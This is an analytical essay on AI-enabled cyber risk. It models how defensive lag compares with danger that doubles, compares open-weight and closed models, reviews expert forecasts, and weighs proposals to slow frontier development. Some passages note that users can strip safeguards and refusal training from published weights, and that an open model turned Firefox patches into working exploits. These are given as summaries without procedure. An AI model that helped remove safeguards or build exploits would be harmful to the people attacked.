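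The security record also casts doubt on the idea that preventing disasters means giving up the chance to learn from failures. Microsoft learned from worms that killed nobody, so a safeguard against failures that kill 10,000 people need not remove the smaller incidents that people learn from. Later attacks also don't always meet the same defences. Halstead and Righetti note that WannaCry had no Windows 10 victims that Microsoft knew of, because the newer system had better protection.

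The premise about delay is most plausible for safeguards that let a developer sell a stronger model, as Anthropic's classifiers did for Claude Opus 4. The philosophers suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so advance faster. The premise is much less plausible for patching hospital computers or detecting new diseases, which protect people without making AI more powerful. The philosophers accept ordinary measures to limit damage unless they speed up AI development.

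### Doubling times and delays

Computer security's slow responses would be more harmful in a field where danger grows faster. Suppose danger doubles every *T* months and defenders always have the defence that would have matched the danger *L* months ago. Their defence then matches a fraction of the present danger equal to

2^(−L/T)

If danger doubles every six months and defence trails by 18 months, danger doubles three times during that delay, so the defence matches only one eighth of the current danger. If danger doubles every 24 months, a defence with the same delay matches about 59 per cent of it.

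| Delay before the defence is in place | Danger doubles every 6 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 85% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| 6 months | 50% | 59% | 71% | 84% |
| 18 months | 13% | 21% | 35% | 59% |
| 36 months | 2% | 4% | 13% | 35% |

In the computer-security record, the median time to completely repair a listed flaw was 43 days in 2025, and about three years passed between Code Red and the Windows update that turned on the firewall for most users. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

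How fast danger grows is harder to measure. AISI found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The repair workload in Qualys's records doubled about once a year between 2022 and 2025. Neither figure measures expected harm, which could grow more slowly if the new abilities help attackers little, or much faster if they remove the last obstacle to an attack.

The model assumes a strictly proportional response, so it isolates the effect of delay. If the danger doubles every six months and the response lags by 18 months, seven eighths of the danger is unmatched at any time. Because that share stays constant, the unmatched danger also doubles every six months.

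Defenders can do better than the model predicts if they act on forecasts, as Anthropic did when it prepared stronger safeguards before its next AI model was ready. They will do worse if danger jumps suddenly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI's tests began in 2023. If a single release quadruples the danger, defences that were proportionate before it will be only a quarter of what is needed until defenders respond.

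### Models that nobody can recall

The most effective defence in the security record was the automatic update, which let Microsoft protect hundreds of millions of computers whose owners did nothing. The developer of a closed model has a similar power, because it can improve a safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these options. Users can then remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors.

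Open-weight models are also close behind closed models in hacking ability. Lee and Barry (2026) compared the two for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, compared with 157 for a closed model from March and 162 and 165 for two from April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

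For general ability the gap is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap grows by a day every day until the next open release. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

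It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. For hacking, AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026, a slight increase. Even if the gap holds steady, freely available models become more dangerous as closed models improve. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one.

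Defenders can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to prepare if they start work when a closed model first shows a new ability. If the gap is six months, a defence that takes 18 months trails the open-weight danger by 12 months instead of 18. If danger doubles every six months, the defence then matches a quarter of the danger instead of an eighth. A repair that takes 43 days would be finished before open-weight models caught up, but a new law probably would not.

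A developer of open-weight models has to add protections before release. Moonshot tried to do this by cutting hacking data before it published Kimi's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi might have been more dangerous without that step, but it still reached the level of June's closed models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weaker measure because users can often reverse it, and some developers hardly seem to have tried. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

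### Forecasts that were too slow

Preparation also depends on foreseeing the danger. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). They asked about "elite exploits", which spread without any action by a user, take control of the machine and work against widely used software. Respondents estimated when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop one in three months of full-time work.

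The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Mythos appeared, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both forecasts "now appear conservative". They did not think AI had reached the bar, because Anthropic had not released Mythos publicly without strong safeguards against hacking. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it. Open-weight models with similar test scores have since appeared, though those scores do not establish what a moderately skilled hacker can do with a model in three months.

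The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each wave, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. It suggests that people can understand a danger but misjudge when it will arrive. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to assume that the ability was widely available. An organisation that believed the experts and planned to be ready in 2031 would be four years late if the ability arrived in 2027.

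People corrected their views quickly once they saw the new models. In June 2026, about two months after Mythos Preview, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) explains that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. CISA's three-day deadline for the worst flaws came the same month. Two months is a short delay by the standards of computer security, but it used up much of the preparation time that the open-weight gap allows.

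### Help for defenders

AI can find flaws for the people who repair them as well as for attackers. In Anderson's imaginary program, which has a million bugs, the attacker starts by finding one and the defender finds about 1 per cent of them. If AI makes every hour of testing more productive for both, and the defender repairs each bug at once, it could help attackers at first and defenders later.

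| Gain in productivity | Bugs the attacker finds | Share of them the defender missed | Usable bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

At first the attacker benefits more, because most of the extra bugs are ones the defender has not found yet. Beyond a gain of about 650-fold, the defender has removed so many bugs that the attacker is worse off than before AI. If early access gives the 100-fold gain to the defender alone, the attacker's expected number of usable bugs falls from 1 to 0.37.

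Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about such a policy, in which vetted defenders would use an unrestricted model for four months before its developer released the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

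The table's least realistic assumption is that flaws are repaired immediately. Programmers sometimes publish a correction in a program's source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can read the correction to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start in finding flaws therefore protects users only if repairs reach them quickly. AI could speed up repair too, but defenders were already falling behind in 2025.

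Events since the release of GLM-5.3 offer an early test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, but more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of new harm. He expected attacks to increase faster, but without a sudden jump in risk.

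A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of turbulence. Reports that security responders were under strain seemed to him a sign that the system was working. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A hacker using the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

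However, a few quiet weeks are weak evidence. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99 per cent chance that able hobbyists would release a destructive worm within a year. If such a release is equally likely at any time, the chance of seeing one in the first two months is only about 54 per cent, and lower if writing the worm takes months. So far the evidence fits Lambert's view better than it fits predictions of immediate disaster, but it is also consistent with a delayed disaster.

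### Who can act and who pays

A few companies make the leading closed models, and they can change the safeguards for all their users at once, much as a hosting company can patch all its customers' servers. If they perceive a danger, they don't have to persuade millions of computer owners to act. In this respect AI may be easier to protect than the internet was.

But these few people bear only part of the harm. Microsoft paid for its security reforms partly because it lost money and goodwill with each major flaw. Most victims of a pandemic would not be an AI developer's customers, and the developer can lose no more than it is worth. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the cost, even if a court could trace the damage to its model.

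Competition weakens the incentive further, as in the models of interdependent security. In August, Axios described Chinese developers pressing ahead with open-weight models that were better at hacking, while some American companies slowed releases because of security risks. But Z.ai, a Chinese developer, at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, though it published the weights soon afterwards. Competition evidently leaves room for some caution, especially when it delays a release by only a few weeks.

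### Slowing the danger instead

When defence cannot speed up, slowing the growth of the danger can have the same effect in the lag model. With an 18-month delay and a six-month doubling time, halving the delay to nine months raises the match from 13 to 35 per cent, and so does lengthening the doubling time to 12 months.

Amodei (2026) made the same case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that prevention "has time to keep up". Amodei heads a leading developer, so this amounts to an admission that safeguards were not keeping pace by themselves.

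In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says it postponed the first stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

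The lag model gives a rough estimate of what such waits could achieve. Suppose each generation of models doubles the danger and normally takes six months, defence trails by 18 months, and the wait delays the whole next generation. A 14-day wait then raises the match between defence and danger from 12.5 to about 14.5 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days raises it to between 21 and 25 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because engineers can keep working with older models during the wait and other companies may not wait.

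In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may have less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down. That is a reason for someone else to set the pace, but not an argument against slowing down.

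If a slowdown stopped only closed-model developers for three months and open-weight developers continued, the gap that Raschka measured would disappear, and defenders would no longer see new abilities in a closed model first. Open-weight developers might slow down too if they depend on copying closed models, but nobody can count on that.

Defenders must also keep working during a slowdown. People relaxed after Code Red and after floods once the shock had passed. If a slower pace makes people feel safer and they take twice as long to act, their delay grows from 18 months to 36. Even if the danger doubled every 12 months instead of every six, their defences would still match only an eighth of it.
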